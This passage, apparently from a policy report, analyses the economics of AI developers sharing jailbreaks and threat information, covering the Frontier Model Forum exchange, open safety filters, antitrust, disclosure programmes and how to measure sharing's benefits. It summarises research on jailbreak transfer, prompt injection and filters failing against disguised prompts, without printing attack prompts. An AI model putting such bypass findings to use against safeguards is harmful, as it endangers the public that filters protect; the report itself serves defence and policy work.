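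The firm is better off in both cases because its security spending falls by more than its expected losses rise. But this calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. If a breach also hurts the public, sharing could do more harm than good even if it raises the risk only slightly.

Gordon and colleagues propose that members of a sharing group pay for one another's losses. In the example with full sharing, A would owe 250 whenever B suffered a breach. In return, A would receive a fixed payment of about 2.6 each period, which is B's expected loss if both firms do what is best for the pair. The payments cancel out on average, but A loses money by withholding anything that would protect B. The group would have to verify every loss and know how each firm's spending affects its risk. The scheme might work for breaches of a developer's own computers, but when somebody misuses a model against a hospital,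 the loss doesn't appear in any developer's accounts.

Real firms seemed reluctant to share. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident. Fewer than 10% notified an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), an industry body for exchanging threat reports.

### How sharing can soften competition

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result by considering how customers respond. In their model, two competitors choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. A firm that shares can lose customers if news of its breaches gets out. But sharing helps the other firm improve its security, which makes people more willing to buy from that firm.

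To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose A and B each sell 90 units, minus one unit for every dollar of their own price, plus half a unit for every dollar of the other's. Neither has production costs. If A shares information, it loses 3 sales at any given price and B gains 27.

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
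| Only A shares | 62 | 74 | 3,844 | 5,476 |
| Both share | 76 | 76 | 5,776 | 5,776 |

A gains even when it shares alone. B can charge more for a product people trust, and once B raises its price, A can raise its own without losing as many customers. With these numbers, A profits from sharing if B gains more than four times as many sales as A loses. If the products were closer substitutes, so that A gained 0.8 of a unit for every dollar B added to its price, the threshold would fall to 2.5. Stronger competition therefore makes sharing more attractive in this model. Larger firms also share more, and a firm that shares more encourages its rival to share and to invest in security.

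All this depends on B's extra customers being new to the market. If they switch from A instead, the spillover is negative and neither firm shares anything. The incentive to share also weakens when the cost of security grows with sales, because A's information then lowers B's cost per unit and B may use the saving to cut its price.

Even in the favourable case, the firms share less than they should. A body that set sharing to maximize its members' joint profits would have them share more than they choose to on their own, but still less than would be best for the firms and their customers together.

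### AI developers in the two models

Neither model includes attackers who change their targets, and both cover only firms and their customers. Gordon and colleagues' model still describes the sharing of jailbreaks well. Developers who receive shared jailbreaks may be tempted to cut back their own testing, though less so when developers see different attacks.

Gal-Or and Ghose's model fits less well because it assumes that customers can tell how much each firm shares. A bank that buys access to an AI model may know that the developer belongs to a sharing group, but not whether the developer has ever sent the group anything. General confidence in AI matters to every developer, but confidential sharing can increase it only by preventing incidents.

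Their warning about costs that grow with sales is more useful. A filter runs on every request, so a developer that shares a way to run filters at half the cost lowers its rival's cost per request. Information that reduces a rival's false alarms makes the rival's product more pleasant to use. Developers may therefore be more willing to share the attack patterns they have found than the engineering that makes their filters fast and accurate.

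A developer might also gain from a rival's failure, a possibility Gordon and colleagues deliberately exclude. When Anthropic had to switch off Claude Fable 5, its customers needed another model. That gives competitors a reason to keep quiet about a weakness, unless they expect the next restriction to affect them too.

### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The main exchange among AI developers belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 all six of its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

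- **Vulnerabilities:** jailbreaks, corrupted training data and other ways past a model's safeguards.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them, including who may be responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern:** signs that models could help with biological or chemical weapons or serious hacking, or act dangerously on their own.

The last category can be useful before any attack has happened. A developer that finds that its newest model is unexpectedly good at hacking can warn the others that theirs may soon be too.

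Before the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published its threat reports.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop test data and guidance for dual-use prompts, which could serve either an honest or a harmful purpose. It planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies.

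The Frontier Model Forum was still working on that expansion in May, according to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Members may use what they receive only for nine safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. The restriction matters because competitors could also use a list of a developer's weaknesses to win sales.

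The Frontier Model Forum says that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it hasn't published how many attack patterns members shared, which members sent them, or how many led to a fix. Its description would fit either frequent sharing or each company sending a few old files. From Gordon and colleagues' model, we would expect something closer to the second, though six companies that deal with each other for years have more reason to cooperate than two that choose once.

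The exchange has to keep its contents secret, but it can publish totals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public information about how much members use the exchange. Attackers would learn almost nothing from an annual count of the patterns sent and the fixes made, and members could use it to see whether anybody was free-riding.

### Sharing to prevent the copying of models

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to use the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which developers often do to make smaller versions of their own models. It is adversarial when an outsider does it without permission to build a competing product, so the exchange now involved the members' commercial interests more directly than before. OpenAI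 confirmed that it was taking part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment.

A person familiar with US officials' findings said that unauthorized distillation cost American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Developers also argue that copied models often lack safeguards. That worry is legitimate, but the lost profit would give them reason to fight copying even if every copy were safe.

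An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from jailbreaks. Suppose A spends $1 million documenting a network of accounts that is copying models, then tells B. This lets B stop a copy that would have cost B $10 million in sales and A $6 million, since a cheap copy of B's model also competes with A's. A comes out $5 million ahead. If A instead spends the $1 million documenting a jailbreak, and this prevents misuse that would have cost B $2 million and the public $10 million, A recovers none of its money.

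So sharing is easiest when a company protects itself by helping to protect a rival. Copying also gives the members a common opponent, and pooling their records may reveal a campaign that has spread its requests over several companies. But a strong private interest can't be strictly necessary, because the same companies had agreed to share jailbreaks a year earlier. Nobody has published how much they share about either jailbreaks or copying, so it isn't known whether they share more about copying.

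Private interest wasn't enough either. People familiar with the arrangement said it remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed. An exchange meant to protect profits from foreign competitors is bound to look more suspicious than one meant to prevent bioterrorism.

### Filters that anyone can use

Some developers share filters with everyone, not just members of an exchange. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are all free to download, as is WildGuard, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Users of gpt-oss-safeguard write their own rules for what it should block, which partly solves the problem of companies wanting to block different things.

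The developer or the nonprofit's donors pay to build the filter, but each company that uses it still pays to run it. If checking a request costs a tenth of a cent, a company that handles a billion requests a year spends $1 million a year running the filter, even if the filter itself is free. Somebody also has to pay to update the filter as attackers find ways around it, and donors may find that less appealing than funding something new.

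A commercial developer can have several selfish reasons to give a filter away:

- It may have already built most of the filter for its own use.
- If it releases open-weight models, customers will be more willing to build products on them when a filter is available.
- Outsiders may find the filter's mistakes and report them.
- Fewer accidents at small companies mean less pressure for restrictions on everyone.

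None of these is a reason for a developer to give away its best filter. The developer may prefer to keep that one as a selling point and because an attacker who downloads a filter can test thousands of prompts against it unnoticed.

If many companies use the same filter, one flaw can expose them all. Whether this is worse than separate filters depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose ten developers each have their own filter, and each filter has an independent 5% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is about 40%. If all ten share one filter with the same risk, the chance of any failure is only 5%, but a failure exposes all ten. An attacker who needs just one unprotected model is therefore worse off with the shared filter.

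For harm to a developer's own customers, such as fraud against users of a shopping assistant, the expected number of failures is one every two years whether developers use a common filter or separate ones. But with a common filter, they happen ten at a time, which could overwhelm the people who have to respond.

A common filter may also fail more often, because bypassing it gives attackers access to ten models instead of one, so they have reason to try harder. If this raised the risk of failure above 40%, even the first advantage would disappear. It is probably best for each developer to use the common filter along with its own. If the failures are independent, an attacker then has a 2% chance in a given year of finding a developer whose two filters have both failed.

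### Antitrust law

Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from making agreements that harm their customers, and regular meetings about security give them an opportunity to make such agreements. In the earlier example from Gal-Or and Ghose, two competing firms each charge 60 before any sharing, but they would each charge 90 if they used their meetings to fix prices. AI developers might also be tempted to agree on how soon to release their next models.

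The companies seem to disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption, or at least to have changed their emphasis. In April, people familiar with the distillation exchange wanted more clarity from the government. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. He pointed out that airlines also help each other with safety. The two positions are compatible if the legal risk lies mainly in joint action against competitors.

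Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. A person familiar with the matter said that lawmakers had included it in the annual defence bill. Such an exemption would reassure cautious lawyers at little risk to customers, provided it covered technical information but not prices, customers or release dates. It would also help smaller developers, which have less money for lawyers and may not share at all if the law is unclear.

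### Protection for sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from certain lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats and vulnerabilities with the government or each other. But the law was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods. It lapsed briefly during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

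The current extension of the cyber threat-sharing law ends on 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but by early November the Senate hadn't begun floor debate on its own version. Banks and utilities are among the industries asking for the longer extension, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) identifies the obstacle as Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

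A longer extension would be worth having, since a company can hardly build a permanent exchange on protection that expires every few months. It wouldn't settle which jailbreaks are covered, though, because Congress wrote the law for attacks on computer systems. The law may cover a jailbreak that produces hacking tools, but it doesn't obviously cover one that produces advice on growing a virus. The Banks–Schiff proposal mentions biological threats but, as described, deals only with antitrust.

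### Confidentiality, leaks and liability

Recipients may fail to keep a report secret. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two incidents at CERT, a government-sponsored centre that collects reports of software flaws. In January 2003, the security company NGSS cut its ties with CERT after claiming that the centre had passed NGSS's findings to third parties, including possible competitors. In the other, a hacker intercepted CERT's documents about a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details on a public mailing list.

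Leaks become more likely as a group grows. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking a given attack pattern, the chance that at least one does is about 6% with six members and 45% with sixty. The group could still include small developers by sending a warning to everybody and the full pattern only to developers whose models are likely to be vulnerable. Once they have fixed their models, a leak does much less damage.

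Developers also worry about how governments will use the information. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a duty to file official reports. Its members would benefit from lighter rules, but the worry is credible because Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June after Amazon told the White House about the Fable jailbreak. A developer that describes its weaknesses to five rivals gives each of them information it could take to the government.

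But government officials need to know about serious incidents. The Forum sensibly suggests requiring developers to report events above a clearly defined threshold and letting them discuss near misses and early warnings in a voluntary exchange.

Receiving information carries a legal risk as well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a developer's records of its models' dangers could help plaintiffs prove negligence. A developer might therefore prefer not to hear about a jailbreak. The law could remove this incentive by protecting companies that pass information on, while still letting a victim sue a developer that knew about a serious flaw and did not fix it.

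### Reports from outside researchers

People who don't work for AI developers find many jailbreaks but often have nowhere to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work for AI safety organizations, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered definite ways to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their flaw-reporting programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of dangerous request, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

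OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. The agreements stop researchers from publishing a technique before the developer can block it, but don't clearly allow them to tell a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Other developers can therefore remain exposed to a jailbreak that one developer has paid for.

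Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids this problem. Anyone can send a report without signing an agreement, and researchers are allowed to tell other affected developers. But the programme pays nothing, which may deter people who could sell a jailbreak to criminals instead.

Google says disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because developers can block some classes of jailbreak quickly. Even if Google is right about the hardest cases, it could accept reports while it worked on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed waiting period. Researchers could inform governments and other developers immediately.

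### Proposals for a sharing centre

A dedicated centre could collect reports from developers and outsiders and pass them to everyone affected. Experts seem to favour the idea. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank ways to improve AI security. Better sharing of information and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, though this ranking reflects opinions and isn't evidence that sharing works. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, the contractor behind the summer's misdirected tests. The paper discloses that the company could profit from several of its recommendations, but information sharing isn't among those it lists.

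The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis center for AI, partly to deal with distillation. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 14 July 2026 the White House announced a different body, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the response to security flaws that AI discovers. A week later Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents.

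Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreaks all year, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would fund rewards for the researchers who report jailbreaks, and would have a limited period to fix their models before those researchers could publish. The clearinghouse would publish how often jailbreaks occurred and how long each developer took to fix them.

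| Proposal | Who sends information | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider Frontier Model Forum exchange | Members and other leading developers | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Outside researchers have no direct way in |
| Government-backed AI centre | AI companies and agencies | Attacks on AI companies, including distillation | Companies may fear what officials do with the reports |
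| Gold Eagle | Industry, operators of critical infrastructure and agencies | Software flaws that AI discovers | Not designed for jailbreaks |
| Independent clearinghouse | Users and outside researchers | Jailbreaks | Needs developers' money and cooperation |

Gold Eagle, a centre meant to speed up repairs, already exists, but industry associations told Congress that it depends on the protections in the 2015 law. If these lapse in December, its work could be delayed. CERT, which has coordinated software fixes since 1988, is a working model for the independent clearinghouse. In July, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT's process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers don't have to respond to the reports.

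The clearinghouse would fill the largest gap, because it would reach developers outside the Forum and people outside the industry. It would also weaken the Forum's leverage, because developers could get attack patterns without joining.

One way to keep some of that leverage is to share different types of information on different terms. Any developer with a vulnerable model could receive the warning and the attack pattern free, because an unprotected model endangers other people too. Training data and intelligence about attackers, which cost more to produce and are riskier to spread, could go only to developers that contribute their own and protect what they receive.

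## Measuring the spillovers

Developers need some idea of how much good sharing does, whatever terms they share on. The quantity to measure is the sharing effect, which is the harm a recipient avoids because another developer shared something. It can't be observed directly, since a developer either receives an attack pattern or doesn't, and nobody can see both outcomes. Researchers more often measure the transfer rate, the fraction of attacks found on one model that also work on another, but it can be very different from the sharing effect.

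### From a transfer rate to a sharing effect

Suppose developer A shares 200 attack patterns with developer B (the numbers here are invented). Of these, 90 work on B's system, so the transfer rate is 45%. But B's own testers would soon have found and fixed 30 of the 90. B retrains its filter on the other 60 and stops 45 of them. Attackers then replace 15 of those 45 with new attacks that work just as well.

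| Step | Patterns left |
|---|---|
| A shares them | 200 |
| They work on B's system | 90 |
| B would not have fixed them anyway | 60 |
| B's retrained filter stops them | 45 |
| Attackers don't replace them | 30 |

The lasting effect is 30 patterns out of 200, or 15%. As a formula, it is

t × (1 − a) × f × (1 − r)

where t is the transfer rate, a is the share of the working attacks that B would have fixed anyway, f is the share of the rest that the new filter stops, and r is the share of those that attackers replace. In this case, 0.45 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.15.

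With the same transfer rate, the effect could be anything from zero to 45%. A developer with a lower transfer rate can also gain more than B. For example, if only 40 of the patterns work on C's system, but C stops them all, would otherwise have fixed none of them, and faces no replacements, the lasting effect for C is 20%.

Temporary protection has some value too. Suppose A's patterns let B fix the 30 it would have fixed anyway six weeks sooner, and attackers need four weeks to replace the 15. Count one pattern out of action for one week as a pattern-week. Over a year, B gains:

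- from the 30 patterns it stops for good: 30 × 52 = 1,560
- from the 15 that attackers replace: 15 × 4 = 60
- from the 30 it fixes sooner: 30 × 6 = 180

If attackers replaced all 45 patterns within four weeks, the lasting effect would be zero, but B would still gain 360 pattern-weeks. When attacks change quickly, most of the benefit may come from blocking them sooner.

Pattern-weeks still have to be converted into harm. If each one would have cost B $100, avoiding 1,800 of them saves B $180,000. B also has to count the legitimate requests that its retrained filter newly blocks. Suppose the false-alarm rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1% and customers send 20 million legitimate requests a year. B then blocks 20,000 more of them. Sharing leaves B $80,000 better off if each newly blocked request costs it $5, but $20,000 worse off if each costs $10.

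### Do attacks carry over to commercial systems?

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) studied 20 open-weight models in 380 pairs and found that similarity between two models predicts whether jailbreaks transfer. This doesn't settle how often they transfer between commercial systems, where an attack usually has to get past filters as well as the model's own training. Business Standard reports that in Anthropic's tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. If 90 of A's patterns worked on B's model without its filter, but the filter already stopped 95% of those, only four or five would work on the whole system.

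Commercial systems also differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, ran the same attacks under the same conditions against four leading commercial models. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models and none for the two strongest. An average transfer rate for the industry would therefore be a poor guide to any one developer.

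FAR.AI's tests used combinations of publicly documented techniques, so passing them doesn't rule out vulnerability to other attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two strong models, to help with a cyberattack. A fixed set of attacks can also understate transfer, because a criminal whose jailbreak fails on B's system may be able to make it work with a small change.

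### Do defences carry over?

A defence that stops an attack on one model may fail on another, even if the attack works on both. *AEGIS* (2025) tests this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The researchers tuned the wording of a defence on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, then used it unchanged on three other models.

| Model | Attacks detected before tuning | Attacks detected after tuning | Gain |
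|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (used for tuning) | 8% | 84% | 76 points |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 15% | 14 points |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 62% | 98% | 36 points |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 4% | 39% | 35 points |

The tuned wording raised detection by almost the same amount in Gemini-2.5-flash and the smaller Gemini model. Gemini-2.5-flash reached a much higher final detection rate because it already caught 62% with the untuned wording. The transfer rate is this final detection rate, whereas the sharing effect is the gain over the untuned wording. GPT-4.1-nano gained least, although it comes from the same developer as the model used for tuning.

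A larger experiment also suggests that the developer's name is an imperfect guide to which models can share defences. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tuned defences on some of 82 models from 24 providers and applied them to the rest. These defences change what the model reads without changing the model itself. A defence borrowed from the model that answered test questions most similarly worked 4.1% better than one borrowed from the same provider. Defences from three well-chosen models were enough to cover the whole group.

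If these results hold for commercial systems, B may gain most from developers whose models resemble its own, because attacks and defences are both more likely to carry over between similar models. However, Helm and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks, so they didn't test how attackers would respond to the borrowed defence.

Attacks may carry over to other models more easily than defences do. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025) describes simulated AI agents that try to extract private information from other agents. When the researchers changed the defending agent's model, attacks designed for the old model mostly still worked, though usually less well, and the defences lost more of their effectiveness. This is a reason to send B the attack pattern along with any finished defence, so that B can check the defence on its own system.

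### How filters handle unfamiliar attacks

None of these experiments trained a filter on one commercial developer's records and tested it at another. The closest evidence comes from filters tested on attacks that were not in their training data.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a small test of Llama Guard, Meta's free filter. The filter blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded dangerous prompts. When the researchers disguised the same prompts in three ways that were new to the filter, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%. These figures are rough, with only 100 prompts per method, but the drop is large enough that a developer could benefit substantially from seeing an attack in advance.

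*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a much larger test, with about 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. The filters in this study read a model's internal activity. When training and test prompts came from the same collections, as is usual, a filter gave a malicious prompt a higher danger score than a harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin left an entire collection out of the training and tested the filter on it, the figure fell to 91.2%, which means the filter ranked the two prompts wrongly about 22 times as often. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

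The trouble arose partly because filters learned to recognize which collection a prompt came from. A separate classifier could identify the collection 96.6% of the time. If one collection holds only attacks and another only office emails, a filter can score well by learning to recognize office emails. Several standard remedies didn't close the gap.

Shared data could cause the same problem. If A sends B only attacks, and B adds harmless requests from its own records, B's new filter may partly learn to tell A's records from B's. It would then do well in B's internal tests but worse in use. A could reduce this risk by also sending harmless requests from the same source as the attacks, if it can do so without exposing its customers.

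How much B gains also depends on its own work. *Rapid Response*, a 2024 experiment, retrained filters on a few observed jailbreaks and automatically generated variants of them. Retraining benefited more from additional variants than the other defences did. Without any variants, a simpler defence that added a warning to the prompt did better than retraining. The value of f could therefore differ greatly between two recipients of the same pattern.

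A filter that catches more attacks may also block more legitimate requests. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) presents a guard that compares new prompts with known attacks. The guard caught every attack in several families, including some that researchers had built against particular models. It also flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation filter. At these rates, the guard would flag 320,000 of B's 20 million legitimate requests a year, and Llama Guard 4 would flag 20,000.

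### What would have happened anyway

The share of attacks that B would have fixed by itself (a) is hard to measure because B rarely keeps its old defences running after it learns something new. Some newer methods could raise this share by letting B stop A's attacks without receiving them.

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses the transfer of jailbreaks between models. Several very small models draft replies to a prompt before it reaches the main model, and a filter reads the drafts. A jailbreak built for a large model often leaves signs in the small models' replies. Compared with a filter that reads only the prompt, this method cut missed attacks by 32.4% on average, while both handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly. The standard deviation of this reduction was as large as the average, so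 the benefit may be small for some attacks.

*AnchorRep* (2026) sets a stricter test for a defence of this kind. The attacker prepares a jailbreak on one model and uses it on another, and the defender has seen neither the attack nor the model used to prepare it. The better a defence performs under these conditions, the less a shared pattern adds to it.

But many developers may not use what is already available. The techniques in FAR.AI's tests were public, and other leading developers already defended against them, yet they still worked on the two weak systems. The developers of those systems may have lacked staff, given the work low priority or worried about blocking customers. Another copy of the pattern would solve none of these problems. A low value of a therefore doesn't guarantee a large sharing effect, because the same problems may keep both a and f low.

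The same tests offer some evidence about r, the share of blocked attacks that attackers replace. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the dangerous requests in a field cost under $300 for each of the weak models and above $14,200 for the strong ones. If B's model is one of the weak ones and has 400 working jailbreaks, blocking 45 leaves attackers with 355, and they can find more for under $300 each. Sharing may therefore do the most lasting good for developers that are already fairly well protected, even though others need it more.

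### Records from other fields

Cybersecurity companies have sold threat feeds for years. These feeds list indicators, such as internet addresses and files, that the companies associate with attackers. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the feeds of two leading vendors. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the indicators overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on average. When an indicator did appear in both feeds, one vendor listed it about a month later than the other.

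If AI developers' records overlap as little, B would rarely have known what A knows, and a would be low. A month's head start would also be valuable against attacks that soon change. But records of jailbreak techniques probably overlap more than records of internet addresses, because attackers can replace addresses at will. Low overlap can also mean that each vendor sees only a small part of what attackers do, or that some entries are wrong. The comparison measures coverage and speed, but even thousands of unique warnings might not prevent any break-ins.

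Child-safety programmes come a little closer to measuring results. Lantern, which the industry's Tech Coalition runs, lets companies tell one another about accounts and material that break child-safety rules. The coalition's 2023 announcement described a trial in which the file-hosting company MEGA shared web addresses it had removed. Meta investigated them and took down more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts. That figure still measures activity, so it doesn't show how many children were protected. Meta might have found some of the accounts later by itself, and their owners may have opened new ones.

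The number of hashes in the counter-terrorism database is an even weaker measure because it counts what companies have contributed, not what the hashes prevent. A hash that never matches anything prevents nothing, while one that stops a video from spreading in the hour after an attack could do more good than a million others.

LoJack, a hidden car tracker, remains the best example of a measured spillover because researchers could count stolen cars whether or not the owners had bought the device. AI misuse has no equivalent of a police record for every stolen car. Fraud victims seldom know whether a model wrote the message they received, or which developer's model it was.

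### Weighting attacks by severity

In the worked case, each of the 200 patterns counts equally. But a jailbreak that helps shut down a hospital matters far more than one that helps someone write a rude email. Developers have begun to agree on a scale for these differences in severity, though so far only for hacking.

Anthropic proposed a draft in July 2026 with five levels, from informational to critical. It adds up scores for capability gain (how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools), breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. The Frontier Model Forum followed in November with version 1.0 of its own scale, which is strikingly similar, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* points out. The Forum scores each of its four factors from 0 to 3:

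| Factor | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing that existing tools don't offer | The model can attack about as well as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can use it with little effort |
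| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain limits the total in both versions. Under Anthropic's draft, reviewers can raise a provisional level, for example when the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on its scale before then.

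Either scale could help a sharing group decide which patterns to send first. Using one to add up benefits is harder, because Anthropic calls each level several times more serious than the one below without saying how many times. That number can change which option is better. Suppose B can block either 28 low-severity jailbreaks and two critical ones, or 30 of medium severity. If a low-severity jailbreak counts as 1 and each level is five times as serious as the last, the first option is worth 278 and the second 150. If each level is three times as serious, the first is worth 82 and the second 90.

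A jailbreak's score also depends on other developers' models, because capability gain is measured relative to the tools already available. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* calls the Fable 5 jailbreak minor at most because weaker models found the same flaws, though the article acknowledges that it is based on few specifics. That jailbreak's score would therefore depend partly on what a Chinese developer had released.

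Suppose B blocks 30 serious jailbreaks thanks to A, and a month later another company releases an open-weight model that does all the same things without a jailbreak. The capability gain of all 30 drops to zero. This is a reasonable estimate of future harm, because attackers have an easy alternative. But it would be a bad reason to stop paying A, which did the same work and has no say in what the other company releases. A payment could use the score from the day A shared the pattern, and a later evaluation could use the current score.

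Sharing a technique can also raise its severity score. Anthropic gives a technique no points for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and full points if it is public. A leak by a member of the sharing group therefore makes the technique more severe for every developer that hasn't fixed it.

0DIN, which runs a programme for reporting AI flaws, scores jailbreaks partly by how many companies' models they work on. Under the formula in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a technique that works on the models of five out of five companies scores one point more out of ten than one that works on three, other things being equal. The score helps in deciding whom to warn, but it doesn't measure whether an attacker could get the same help without a jailbreak, which a sharing group would also want to score.

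Neither kind of score measures harm that has happened. Business Standard reports that Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as access to private data, rather than by the technique alone. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous on a model that can reach a company's payment system than on a plain chatbot.

### A study that developers could run

Researchers compared cities that got LoJack early with cities that got it late. Nobody can make the same comparison among the members of the Frontier Model Forum, because they entered their exchange together. The Forum plans to share with other developers, and it could make such a comparison possible by admitting them on different dates, in an order drawn by lot.

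Among existing members, an independent organizer could draw lots for each batch of patterns. Half of the developers would receive the batch at once and the other half twelve weeks later. The organizer would test every developer's system before the batch went out and again after four and twelve weeks, using a set of prompts that no developer had seen. The set would contain:

- the shared patterns and variants of them
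- attacks of other kinds, to see whether the new filters work more broadly
- newly found attacks in each round, to see how quickly attackers adapt
- harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones

Most of what is needed to measure the spillovers already exists in some form. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how well 54 models resist requests about chemical and biological weapons, and keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of more than 1,000 dangerous prompts with a harmless one, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) announced an index that also scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. None of these tests includes random variation in what the developers know.

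Suppose 40% of the test attacks work on each group's systems at the start. After four weeks, 25% work on the systems of developers that received the batch and 34% on the others. The recipients improved by 15 points, but the others improved by 6 without the batch, so the estimated effect of sharing is 9 points. If the gap has shrunk to 3 points after twelve weeks, most of the benefit was temporary.

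The organizer could improve the comparison by pairing similar developers and drawing lots within each pair. Helm and colleagues found that about 50 test prompts, combined with results from other models, were enough to identify the most vulnerable models fairly reliably. Even harmless prompts helped, so the organizer might not need to send dangerous ones at this stage.

Each developer could also run a smaller experiment alone, training one filter with the shared patterns and one without, then testing both on the same prompts. This would show what the patterns add to the filter without requiring any rival to wait. A well-protected system rarely fails, so the developer would need many attempts. In Gray Swan's chemical weapons test, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra is given a 1.4% chance of failing on a single attempt. To have a good chance of detecting a drop from 1.4% to 0.7%, a developer would need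 roughly 3,300 attempts on each filter.

Such tests can't show where the blocked attackers go. To find out, the organizer would also have to look for misuse at developers outside the group. Developers could compare coded details of banned accounts, such as payment card numbers, to see how many reappear elsewhere. If misuse at members fell by 100 cases and misuse at non-members rose by 30 more than expected, the group would have prevented only 70 cases. Even 70 might be too high, because the count would miss attackers who switched to an open-weight model on their own computers.

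### Why the answer would be uncertain

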